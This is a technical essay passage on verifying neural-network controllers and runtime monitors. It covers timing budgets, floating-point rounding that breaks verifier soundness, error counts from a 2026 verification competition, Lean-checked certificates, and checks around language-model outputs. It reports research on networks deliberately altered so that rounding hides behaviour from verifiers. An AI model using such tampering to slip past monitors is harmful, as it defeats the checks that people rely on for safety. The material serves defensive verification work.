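How much computation a monitor has time for depends on which control loop it protects. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) cites a quadrotor that, each second, corrects its attitude 250 times, corrects its position 50 times, and replans 10 times. The table shows how much of each cycle the methods above would use.

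| Computation | Measured time | Attitude loop (4 ms) | Position loop (20 ms) | Planner (100 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin bounds, vehicle network | 1.85 ms on average | 46% | 9% | 2% |
| Dafny certifier, one output | about 8 ms | 200% | 40% | 8% |
| Fang and colleagues' planner | 15 ms at best | 375% | 75% | 15% |
| Satellite certificate monitor | under 16 ms on average | up to 400% | up to 80% | up to 16% |

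The comparison is rough because the times come from different computers, and a processor on a small aircraft may be slower than any of them. Everett and colleagues report an average of 1.85 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 1.62, so some decisions probably took longer than 4 milliseconds.

Figures for the slowest case are more useful. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* reports the longest observed time for a filter that uses a neural barrier function to correct each action. In three test systems, the filter took at most 2.6%, 6.1% and 13% of a 4-millisecond cycle. These figures exclude sensing, communication and the motors' response, which have to fit into the same cycle. There may also be slower cases that the tests didn't observe.

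Ladner and colleagues list an overhead of 5.6 seconds for alpha-beta-CROWN in the 2026 verification competition, which is more than a thousand attitude cycles. Nearly all of this must be startup time, because the organisers measured it by running each tool on trivial networks and taking its shortest time. They used the figure only to adjust the time limits, so that tools that start slowly would not lose computing time. A monitor would start the verifier once, before the car moves, and keep it running, so the startup time would not recur in each cycle.

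The 5.6 seconds therefore do not measure how long each bound takes. The times from Everett and from Fang and colleagues are better evidence that bound propagation can run inside a control loop, but neither group timed alpha-beta-CROWN. A designer would also have to choose which part of the tool to run. Each pass of plain CROWN takes a similar amount of computation, so its delay is fairly predictable. Branch and bound can take a fraction of a second on one box and hours on another, so it is poorly suited to a fixed deadline.

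### Late and unknown answers

Song and colleagues explain that alpha-beta-CROWN can return "unknown" before its time limit if it detects that it cannot reach a verdict. A monitor has to count an "unknown" as a failed check, whether it comes early or at the limit.

A "verified" result that arrives late can be just as useless. If the verifier has proved a claim for p from 1.8 to 2.2, and the car has reached p = 1.6 by the time the result arrives, the proof no longer applies. The region has to include every state the system could reach while the verifier is running. A slower verifier needs a larger region, which loosens the bound.

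When the verifier doesn't return an answer in time, the monitor may have other options to try before the fallback. It may have a stored bound that is looser but still good enough. If branch and bound has run out of time, the bound it has reached so far is sound and may be sufficient. In the satellite monitor, the previous check also remains valid for a while because it covered more than the next cycle. In all these cases, the code that starts the fallback needs its own clock, because if it waited for the verifier, a hung verifier would keep the fallback from starting.

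In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for building safe robots, a decision module checks the state at least once every Δ seconds and switches to the safe controller if the robot could leave the safe set within 2Δ. Suppose the toy car can approach the wall at a speed of up to 1 and Δ is 0.5. The module then switches at any position of 1 or less. If the car is at 1.01, the module doesn't switch, but the car will be no closer than 0.51 at the next check, which leaves half a second for the safe controller to take over.

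The rule fails if the decision module runs late. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of monitors that predict a vehicle's possible positions while it drives, recommends a real-time operating system for this reason. Such a system lets the designer prioritize urgent tasks so that they finish within a set time. The prediction algorithm is proven correct, but the complete system is not, because nobody had verified the safety controller or the code that switches to it.

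## Whether the bounds hold for the program that runs

The bound v ≥ −0.4p + 0.2 describes a function on the real numbers. The car's computer runs a program that approximates this function with numbers of limited length. The bound carries over to the program only if three things are true:

- The mathematics behind the bound is right. For example, the two lines around a ReLU really do enclose it.
- The verifier carried out this mathematics correctly for this network.
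- The program on board computes the function that the verifier analysed, or stays within a known distance of it.

Papers on verification usually prove the mathematics, but a bug in the verifier can still produce a false bound. Tobler and colleagues found such bugs in an earlier certifier. Even a verifier without bugs can analyse a function that differs from the one the car computes.

### How rounding changes a sum

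Most networks run in single precision, a format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the answer is 1. The order of the terms matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision.

A neuron adds up many products, often hundreds or thousands, and a graphics processor splits this sum into parts that it adds in parallel. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, and it can change between runs.

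The toy car's network happens to avoid this problem, because p − 1 and (p − 1)/2 are both exact for any single-precision p between 0.5 and 3. The code around the network may still introduce rounding errors. For example, the program might store the car's position as its distance in metres from a reference point 1,000 kilometres behind the wall, and subtract 1,000,000 to get p. Near one million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a true p of 0.6 becomes 0.625. An error of this size is harmless if the designer knows about it and treats it like a sensor error in the proof.

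### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes two properties that are both often called "sound." A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce.

Verifiers usually achieve theoretical soundness by outward rounding, which means rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting interval contains the exact answer but may not contain the program's answer. For example, the exact sum of 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ is 2. If the verifier adds the two ones first, nothing needs rounding and its interval is [2, 2]. A single-precision program that adds from left to right gets 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier also added from left to right,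 outward rounding would give [0, 4], which contains both answers.

The paper proves that this is a general problem. Interval arithmetic always encloses the exact value, and it also encloses the program's output if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the program. But if the program may add numbers in any order, some sums can produce a result outside the verifier's interval. Sorting the numbers first doesn't solve this, because adding them from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest possible result. The researchers suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard. CROWN has the same weakness because it also evaluates its final formula as a sum in some order.

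To test existing tools, the researchers made networks that work normally in some computing environments and fail in others. One recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits in one precision and 0.11% in another. A second went from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when the batch size rose from one image to ten. All eight verifiers they tested, including beta-CROWN with branch and bound, missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. In one of those two, the behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, although some permitted order of addition would trigger it. An earlier attack by Jia and Rinard had worked only when the verifier and the deployed program used different precisions.

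The results show that these tools are not practically sound in general, but they give little evidence of how often rounding breaks a bound for a network that nobody has tampered with.

### Ordinary networks and tampered ones

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured this for the Dafny-verified certifier, which Murray helped to write. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors itself, but it assumes that the network makes none either.

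Murray searched for false certificates, where the certifier accepts an input as robust but the network classifies a nearby input differently. They exist for all three of the certifier's image networks, but in single precision the search found them only when the allowed change was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, the range was 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. At the certifier's standard settings, which allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary images found no false certificate for any of the three networks in single precision.

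Murray then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors. In the digit network, the errors grew about a millionfold, while the function in exact arithmetic stayed almost the same. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard setting. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the allowed distance that the network classified differently. The altered networks for clothes and colour photographs had 204 and 370 such false certificates. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss some.

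The certifier cannot distinguish the two kinds of network because it does not analyze rounding. Rounding is probably a small correction if the designer trained the network in-house, but it is a security problem if the network came from an unknown source.

### A safety margin for rounding

The certifier requires the winning class to lead each rival by more than the rate times the allowed distance between inputs. Raising the rate can't account for rounding, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the rate and adds a separate allowance for rounding, which must hold for every input within the allowed distance.

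In the earlier example, a rate of 10 and an allowed change of 0.2 required a lead of more than 2.0. If rounding can change the lead by up to 0.001 for any input in range, it can do so for both the original image and the changed one, so the lead must exceed 2.002. An output with a lead of 3.0 passes. In a tampered network where rounding can change the lead by 0.6, the lead must exceed 3.2, so the certifier rejects that output.

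To find the allowance, Murray's method first rules out *overflow*, where a number becomes too large for the format, and then bounds the rounding error layer by layer. A standard result for sums shows why this can work even when nobody knows the order of addition. With ordinary rounding and no overflow, the error in adding n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. This holds for every order. For 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴, it gives an error of at most about 6, so the program's answer must lie between about −4 and 8. That range is wide, but it contains the 0 that the interval [2, 2] missed. Finding the exact worst order may be NP-hard, but a margin needs only a limit that every order respects. It does require the designer to know the number format. If a software update switched the network to half precision, u would be 8,192 times larger.

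The margin removed few certificates on most of Murray's test networks. It removed more on the colour-photograph network, but measurements from a double-precision run before deployment recovered most of them. The new certifier also rejected every false certificate that the earlier searches had found. GPUPoly, part of an existing verifier, also accounts for rounding, but its looser allowance lost it most of its certificates on most of the networks in single precision.

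The method covers fully connected networks whose activation functions need no rounding, such as ReLU but not tanh. The proof checker Rocq has checked the theory, except for some standard facts about matrices, which are assumed as axioms. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate, unverified Python program, so a bug there could still produce a false certificate. Murray developed the proofs with generative AI. Rocq checks each step, but a person still has to confirm that the definitions and axioms match their intended meaning.

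A margin also affects the toy car's proof. Suppose a larger network has the same affine bounds as g, and rounding can move its output by up to 0.001. The next position is then at least 0.499 instead of 0.5. The car is still safe, but it may leave the box, so we can no longer conclude that it stays there forever. If the exact network doesn't move a car at p = 0.5, splitting the box further won't help, because there is no slack at that edge. The designer can look for a region that the network keeps the car strictly inside, or have the monitor repeat the input check at every step.

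### What the competition reveals about verifier errors

A rounding margin does not protect against an ordinary bug in the verifier. The best broad evidence on such bugs comes from the 2026 verification competition, where Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on up to 3,373 tasks in the main track. An incorrect answer cost 150 points and a correct one earned 10. Eight tools had at least one answer marked as incorrect:

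| Tool | Incorrect answers | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all in SAT ReLU, a test with known answers |
| Act | 10 | 7 in digit recognition |
| SobolBox | 2 | both in image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench, a test with hidden counterexamples |

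These numbers cover both false proofs and cases where a tool reported a violation but supplied no counterexample or an invalid one. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples, so its 955 errors are weak evidence against its proofs. The totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum do not separate the two kinds of error.

Alpha-beta-CROWN's one error was probably an invalid counterexample, because the rules count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool refutes it, and no other tool settled that task. In the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, and no competitor produced a valid counterexample to any of them.

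This is reassuring, but the scoring can miss false proofs. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling and searching, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as unsound. The scoring counted 204 of these answers as correct and recorded only two SobolBox errors of any kind. On a set of image classifiers, Act reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported proofs for 123. Act's proofs may all be correct, but the organisers of that set had removed the tasks with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

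Another entry, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors in the main track. Its developers built it with the coding agent Claude Code over two months. The clean record is encouraging, but results that another program can check would be especially useful for a tool built this way.

### Stricter counterexamples and known answers

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the task's conditions within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. For example, the toy car's velocity is never below −1 for p from 0.5 to 3. At p = 3.0001 it is −1.00005, and a rule that ignores small violations would accept this as a counterexample.

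For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly. They ran the network on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running networks, and checked the output. If the output violated the claim exactly, the counterexample was valid and could refute another tool's proof. If the output fell short of violating the claim by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample could not refute another tool's proof.

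The organisers acknowledge that their own run also uses rounded arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the limit could pass on one computer and fail on another. For a monitor, the safest response is to use thresholds that leave some slack.

SAT ReLU is one of two sets of tasks that test the verifiers themselves. It turns 100 logical formulas into networks. Half of the formulas are known to have a solution and half to have none, so every correct answer is known in advance. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both got all 100 right. NeuralSAT made 94 errors elsewhere, which suggests that a perfect score on such a test is weak evidence of correctness in general.

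SoundnessBench includes tasks with hidden counterexamples that the usual gradient search has trouble finding. A tool that can't find the counterexample should answer "unknown", because any claimed proof would be wrong. All eight of NeuralSAT's errors on this benchmark were on tasks for which another tool found a valid counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and proved 14 properties out of 60 tasks. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so results on an independent one would be better evidence.

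The organisers plan to look into using known answers as the reference, and in the longer term they want tools to supply proofs.

### Checking the answer instead of the tool

Checking one answer is easier than proving that a large, changing program always works. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for defining, running and verifying networks inside the proof checker Lean. The framework can read a file of sub-boxes that alpha-beta-CROWN, which two of the paper's authors also develop, exports after branch and bound.

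For each sub-box, the file gives the sides, the lower bounds that alpha-beta-CROWN computed and the thresholds they have to exceed. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean checks that every sub-box lies in the declared region, that every sub-box marked as verified has at least one bound above its threshold, and that the lists of numbers have matching lengths. Lean does not recompute the bounds, so if alpha-beta-CROWN wrote −0.1 where the true minimum was −0.3, the file would still pass for a threshold of −0.2. The format's published fields also don't identify the network, so users have to keep track of which network each file belongs to.

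The listed checks do not test whether the sub-boxes cover the whole region. The current exporter sets the declared region to the smallest box that contains all the sub-boxes, so every sub-box automatically lies within it.

In the earlier twin-neuron example, branch and bound proved d(p) > −0.2 on three pieces: [0.5, 1.125], [1.125, 1.75] and [1.75, 3]. If the exporter lost the middle piece, the declared region would still run from 0.5 to 3, the other two pieces would pass, and Lean would accept the file even though it contained no proof for the middle piece. If the exporter lost the last piece, the declared region would shrink to [0.5, 1.75], and a user would notice only by comparing it with the region the safety proof needs.

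A coverage check would be simple to add. If the sub-boxes lie in the required region and overlap only at their edges, they cover it if and only if their volumes add up to the region's volume. In the example, the lengths 0.625, 0.625 and 1.25 add up to 2.5, the full length from 0.5 to 3. Without the middle piece, the total is 1.875.

A monitor can also avoid the problem by searching the list for a sub-box that contains the current input. If the input falls in a gap, the search finds no match and the input check fails, so the monitor never uses a bound where the file contains none. The search takes longer per step than checking one large box, and an unexpected gap could trigger a warning in the middle of a trip.

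### Recomputing the bounds in Lean

TorchLean has a stronger check, in which Lean recomputes the bounds from the network's weights. TorchLean's *Verification* describes this check for ReLU networks. The outside tool chooses α and supplies it in a file with each neuron's interval and affine bounds. Lean checks that α lies between 0 and 1, recomputes the affine bounds, and rejects the file if they differ from the supplied ones by more than a small tolerance.

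On the piece from 0.5 to 1.125, for instance, the best α for the twin neurons is 0.2. An optimiser might need many steps to find this value, but checking it takes one short calculation:

d ≥ 0.2z − 0.2(z + 0.5) = −0.1.

Lean doesn't need to know how the optimiser found 0.2, because every α from 0 to 1 gives a true bound.

The file can also mark a neuron as on or off throughout a piece, and Lean checks this against the neuron's interval. On the piece from 1.75 to 3, z lies between 0.75 and 2, so Lean accepts "on". On the piece from 0.5 to 1.125, z can have either sign, so Lean rejects "on". The format records only these states, not the adjustable β multipliers that tighten beta-CROWN's bounds after it splits neurons.

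Lean has also checked proofs that TorchLean's interval and affine rules enclose the network's true values for a limited set of operations. For intervals, the set includes addition, matrix products and ReLU, but not the convolutions that many camera networks use. TorchLean can compute bounds for other operations, but the proofs don't cover those bounds.

The bounds that carry these guarantees prove fewer properties. George and colleagues tried to prove 30 properties of digit-recognition networks. Lean's interval bounds proved none of them and its CROWN bounds proved six, while an external version of alpha-CROWN proved 13. The seven additional results count as checked by Lean only if Lean can replay the exported bounds.

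Even the six results from Lean require some trust in the computer's arithmetic. The test used fast built-in floating-point numbers, which run outside Lean's logical core, so the core cannot compute with them or reason about them. TorchLean also includes an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, written in Lean, but one stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

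*Proof-producing verifiers* take the same idea further. They output a record of the whole argument, including why each case is safe and why the cases cover the region, and a much smaller program checks it. If a bug in the verifier produces a bad record, the checker should reject it. Ladner and colleagues cite several research projects on such proofs. Alpha-beta-CROWN's exported sub-boxes fall far short of such a proof because they give the conclusion for each piece without the reasons.

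### The exported network and the running one

A verifier usually analyses an exported copy of the network, and George and colleagues describe several ways the copy can differ from the original. Some exporters run the network once on an example and record the operations, so they miss any branch that this run did not take. The meaning of an operation can change between versions of the file format. The two programs may also pad the edges of an image differently, or one may still be in training mode. In each case, the verifier's proof can be correct for the copy but fail to hold for the original.

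TorchLean reduces this risk by using one definition of the network for both running and verifying it. On a graphics processor, however, fast code from outside Lean does the arithmetic. George and colleagues explicitly assume that this code agrees with the definition, including in its rounding and order of additions.

Converting the weights to a shorter format creates another difference. The toy network's weights, such as −0.5, are exact in binary, but a weight of 0.1 would be rounded to a slightly different number in each format. The designer should therefore verify the converted weights. *No Soundness in the Real World* also mentions fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, as a possible way to make rounding easier to bound. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the total overflows.

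### What a monitor can repair

**Checking the weights.** When the car starts, the monitor can compute a *hash* of the installed weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the hash of the verified weights. This would catch the unverified retrained network from the earlier example before the car moved, whereas the affine output check raises an alarm only once p is above 1.5. Even if the hashes match, the program can still run the network in the wrong precision, give it inputs in the wrong units or use a faulty library. A memory fault can also change a weight later, so the monitor may have to repeat the check during the trip.

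An output or action check tests the number that the program actually produced, so it applies whatever order of addition or library the program used. If a network produced an unsafe velocity only on the car's own hardware, an enforced action check would still block it.

The check has to come after every step that could change the network's output. Suppose the car is at p = 3 and the network correctly outputs a velocity of −1, but a faulty unit conversion then multiplies it by four. A check placed before the conversion would pass, but the motor would receive −4 and the car would end up at p = −1, behind the wall.

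The monitor's check also needs a margin for error in its own arithmetic. If the stored position can be wrong by about 0.03, as with the distant reference point, p + v > 0 is not strict enough, and the monitor should require, for instance, p + v > 0.04.

Even the wording of the monitor's condition can matter. An invalid operation such as dividing zero by zero produces NaN ("not a number"), and every comparison of size with NaN is false. A monitor that raises an alarm if p + v ≤ 0 would therefore let NaN through, while one that accepts the command only if p + v > 0 would reject it.

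Robustness certificates and planners use bounds on outputs that the program hasn't computed, so the monitor has no command to check. The bound itself must then include a margin for rounding. That margin is valid only for the number format and operations the designer assumed, and it offers no protection if the verifier's original bound was wrong.

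## How large a network and region the bounds can cover

A bound that holds on board must also cover the inputs the car will meet. When researchers say that a verifier scales to large networks, they often mean that it can handle millions of parameters over a tiny region, such as slight pixel changes to one photograph. A contract at the boundary usually needs a proof for the whole operating range, and verifiers have produced such proofs mostly for small networks with few inputs.

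The 2026 verification competition had tasks of both kinds. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279. According to Ladner and colleagues, Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%), meaning it found either a proof or a counterexample. Nearly a third of the tasks came from one set of very small text classifiers. It solved all of those tasks and 91% of the rest.

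The table shows six of the 24 task sets.

| Task set | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Average time limit | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Pixel changes to one photograph | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny camera movements | 3.5 minutes | 99 of 100 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Pixel changes to one photograph | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
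| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the state space | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates (Cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Whole state space, within fixed limits | about 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Lattice networks (TLL) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Whole input box | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |

A verifier can handle a large network on a tiny region because few of the network's neurons are unstable there, so it has little to split. However, covering an operating range would take a huge number of such regions. A typical MetaRoom task covers camera movements of up to 0.01 millimetres in either direction along one axis. Covering one metre of movement along that axis would take 50,000 proofs for a single object.

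The number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of inputs. If each box spans a hundredth of every input's range, two inputs need 10,000 boxes and six need a trillion. Branch and bound needs fewer because it splits only the boxes whose bounds are too loose, but the number still grows quickly as inputs are added. The lattice networks, some of which are very large, have only two inputs. Many of their weights are also zero, because their designer combined separate computations into one network.

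Whole-range proofs also depend heavily on splitting (branch and bound). SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the competition, searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and alpha-CROWN without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN. It proved none of the six valid safety certificates. Bounds computed during operation are limited in the same way, because there is rarely time for splitting.

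### When the verifier runs out of time

Verification can be slow even on tiny regions and for networks trained to be easy to verify. For one task set, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Each run checked whether changing every pixel by up to a small amount, between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range, could alter the network's answer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (5%) timed out, and those runs used about 35 days of computing time.

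The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. On small colour photographs with changes of up to 2/255, the verifier certified 66.0% of the images for a standard network and 60.3% for a wider one. But 14.3% of the runs on the wider network timed out, compared with 6.6% on the standard one. If the claims in all the timed-out runs were true, the wider network would have the higher rate, 74.6% compared with 72.6%.

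### Whole-range proofs for controllers

The aircraft study by Teuber and colleagues is still a useful benchmark for whole-range proofs. Each of the two networks they proved safe has 270 neurons and more than 10,000 weights. Within the study's limits, the proofs cover every state in the invariant.

Since then, the kinds of claims that verifiers can settle have expanded more than the size of the controllers. The safety-certificate tasks combine a neural certificate, a controller and the equations of motion in one network. The verifier must show that in every state the certificate respects the safety constraints and the system stays inside the set that the certificate marks as safe. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for six certificates and refuted it for the other six. The largest of these networks has only about 4,000 parameters.

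The competition's new file format also accepts nonlinear conditions, which a braking formula with squared terms requires. On a set of 50 nonlinear cruise-control tasks, alpha-beta-CROWN reported proofs for 34 and counterexamples for the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so each contradicted at least one of those proofs. No tool lost points, which suggests that the disputed counterexample fell short of a violation by less than the scoring tolerance of 0.0001.

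Some networks inside ordinary software are easier to cover because they have very few inputs. A *learned index*, for example, predicts where a database stores a record. If the designer can prove a limit on the prediction error, the database needs to search only a short stretch around the predicted position. The contract pairs an interval of inputs with an interval of outputs, as input and output checks do.

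Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 properties in a set that includes learned indexes, on networks with up to 37 million parameters. But a learned index normally uses several small networks and a switch that chooses between them. Many verifiers can't handle the switch, so the learned-index tasks use one large network trained to replace the whole arrangement, and the proofs don't cover the original design.

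### Verifying a network in pieces

Verifying a large network also takes a lot of memory. To bound the neurons in one layer, the verifier may have to store a coefficient linking each of them to each value in an earlier layer. With 10,000 neurons and 10,000 values, the coefficients take up 400 megabytes in single precision, and with 100,000 of each they take up 40 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes on the graphics card that alpha-beta-CROWN used in the competition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

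One response is to spread the computation over several graphics processors, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues instead divide the verification into smaller problems, which their framework, CoVeNN, gives to an ordinary verifier.

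Suppose the first piece of a network computes f₁ and the second computes f₂. For an input region B, a set A of intermediate values and a set O of acceptable outputs, the argument is:

if f₁(x) ∈ A for all x ∈ B,
and f₂(h) ∈ O for all h ∈ A,
then f₂(f₁(x)) ∈ O for all x ∈ B.

Because the set A is both the guarantee of the first piece and the assumption of the second, the verifier can analyse each piece without carrying its bounds through the whole network.

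But the cut can lose information. Suppose we cut the twin-neuron network just after its ReLUs and let A be the box in which each neuron's output is between 0 and 2. The second piece's output then ranges from −2 to 2, as with interval arithmetic. If A also required the two values to differ by at most 0.1, the range would shrink to between −0.1 and 0.1, but the verifier would also have to prove that the first piece's outputs meet this condition.

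CoVeNN refines its assumptions step by step to keep the smaller problems accurate enough. In a test with 140 properties of seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many as existing leading verifiers. This doesn't mean that CoVeNN can handle a network seven times as large. Cutting the network doesn't reduce the number of inputs, so a wide operating range can still require a lot of splitting.

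### Monitoring the values between two pieces

A monitor could check whether the intermediate values lie in A. If A is a box, this check works like an activation envelope, except that its limits come from a proof instead of training data. An alarm therefore means the same as one from an output check. If the input check passes, the alarm also narrows the search for the fault to the first piece and its bound.

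The intermediate check can also preserve part of a guarantee when the input check fails. Suppose we cut the toy car's network after its ReLU. For p from 0.5 to 3, the neuron outputs a value h between 0 and 2, and the second piece maps h to a velocity between −1 and 0. At p = 0.3, the input is outside this range, but h is 0, which is still between 0 and 2, so the guarantee for the second piece applies.

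In this example, the monitor could just read the velocity. Checking h would be more useful if the second guarantee were about something a single output doesn't show, such as how quickly the output can change. Neither check proves that the car is safe, because the range for h doesn't show how h depends on p.

### Bounds on a language model's scores

Language models are much larger than most of the networks in the competition, and they use the *transformer* architecture, which multiplies many of its computed values by one another. These multiplications make tight bounds difficult to obtain. The competition's set of 200 image-classifier tasks used transformers with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of the tasks.

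*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. At each step, GPT-2 scores each of 50,257 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A certificate shows that the same token keeps the highest score under every small numerical change to one input. Analysing all the scores in detail would take too much computation, so the method analyses only the 20 highest-scoring tokens in detail and uses a coarser bound for the rest.

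In one test on 50 inputs, the method's result matched that of a search for counterexamples 25 times. In the other 25, the method was too conservative. The top token passed the detailed check and failed only because of the coarser bound. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards bounds for large GPT models.

A verifier checks a condition on the numbers it analyses, such as p + v > 0 for the car. Even perfect bounds on a language model's scores would not express a property such as "this instruction is harmless", because the scores determine which token comes next, while harm depends on what the text means and where someone uses it. "Drive forward two metres" is harmless if the road is clear for five metres and dangerous if it is clear for only one, but the model could produce identical scores in both situations.

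A reply also takes many steps, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. A designer could train a second network to label replies as harmful or harmless and try to prove that the label is always "harmless". The proof would depend on labels that can be wrong, as with the network that recognised right-hand bends.

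Specifying the inputs is just as hard. A natural condition might be "every request with this meaning", but a verifier needs a set of numbers. A box around the numbers for one request contains many points that don't correspond to any text, and a different wording of the same request may lie outside the box.

### What the safeNLP tasks prove

The competition's text classifiers, from a set called safeNLP, show what a verifier can prove about language. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. They are meant to serve as filters, for instance to make sure that a chatbot discloses that it is not human when someone asks.

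The researchers first used an existing language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (30 in these tasks) that represents its meaning. For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, they generated variations with the same meaning by changing characters or words, or by having another language model rewrite the whole sentence. The verified region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all these variations.

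The classifier is tiny, with 128 hidden neurons. The verifier has to determine whether the classifier recognises every point in the box. With 20 seconds per task, alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, proving that the classifier does so for 418 boxes and fails to for 662.

A proof guarantees that the classifier will recognise any wording whose embedding falls inside the box, even if nobody tested that wording, but other wordings with the same meaning may fall outside. Suppose the proved box contains twenty versions of "Am I talking to a robot?" and a user asks the same thing in slang. Sentence-BERT, which the proof doesn't cover, could place this question outside the box, and the classifier might miss it. A monitor can at least detect that the embedding is outside the box, using 60 comparisons.

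The 662 refutations also don't prove that the classifier fails on real sentences, because each counterexample is a point in a box that may not be the embedding of any sentence. The classifier may recognise every real sentence in some of those boxes, but the verifier can't prove this because the boxes also contain points that no sentence produces.

### Checking structured outputs instead

A designer who has no useful bound on a language model can still verify the program around it for every possible output. Suppose a language model controls the toy car by writing commands. The surrounding program accepts only "stop", which sets v to 0, or "move" followed by a number, which sets v to that number. If the text has any other form, or if p + v > 0 is false, the program falls back to v = 0.

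The car is then safe whatever text the model writes, as with any enforced action check. A long essay, a misspelt command or an attacker's instruction can make the car stop, but can't send it through the wall. Without a bound on the model, though, the designer can't show in advance that the car will do anything other than stop.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) takes a similar approach to the software around language models. Its framework uses the proof checker Lean 4 to verify the deterministic, structured computations and leaves the model itself outside the proof. For example, if a model reads the prices on an invoice and ordinary code adds them up, a proof can cover the addition but not whether the model read the prices correctly.

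The output can also be a program. In *LACUNA* (2026), a programmer leaves a gap in the code, describes the task in plain language and states the type of result it should produce. A language model fills the gap while the program is running. The compiler checks the new code against the expected type and the surrounding variables before it runs. This check would reject code that returns a sentence where the program needs a number. But a velocity of −5 would pass even at p = 1, because it is a number, so the car would still need its action check.

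These checks apply only to what the structure expresses. If a model drafts emails, a program can verify that the recipient is on an approved list and that the attachment comes from a permitted folder. It can't check in the same way whether the message is misleading. The designer can limit the damage by restricting what the text can trigger, for example by requiring a person to approve each email.

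### Guardrails for an operating system

Some components do produce numbers, but the property that matters depends on how the rest of the system responds. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose *guardrails* for learned components in operating systems, such as networks that predict how fast a disk will respond or decide where to store data. Each guardrail pairs a property with an action to take when the property fails. A compiler would turn the guardrails into monitors that run in the kernel.

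| What the guardrail checks | Example of a property | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The workload resembles the training data | Record the input or retrain the network |
| Outputs | The network allocates no more memory than is available | Switch to the standard policy |
| Behaviour | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds | Lower the priority of other tasks or end them |

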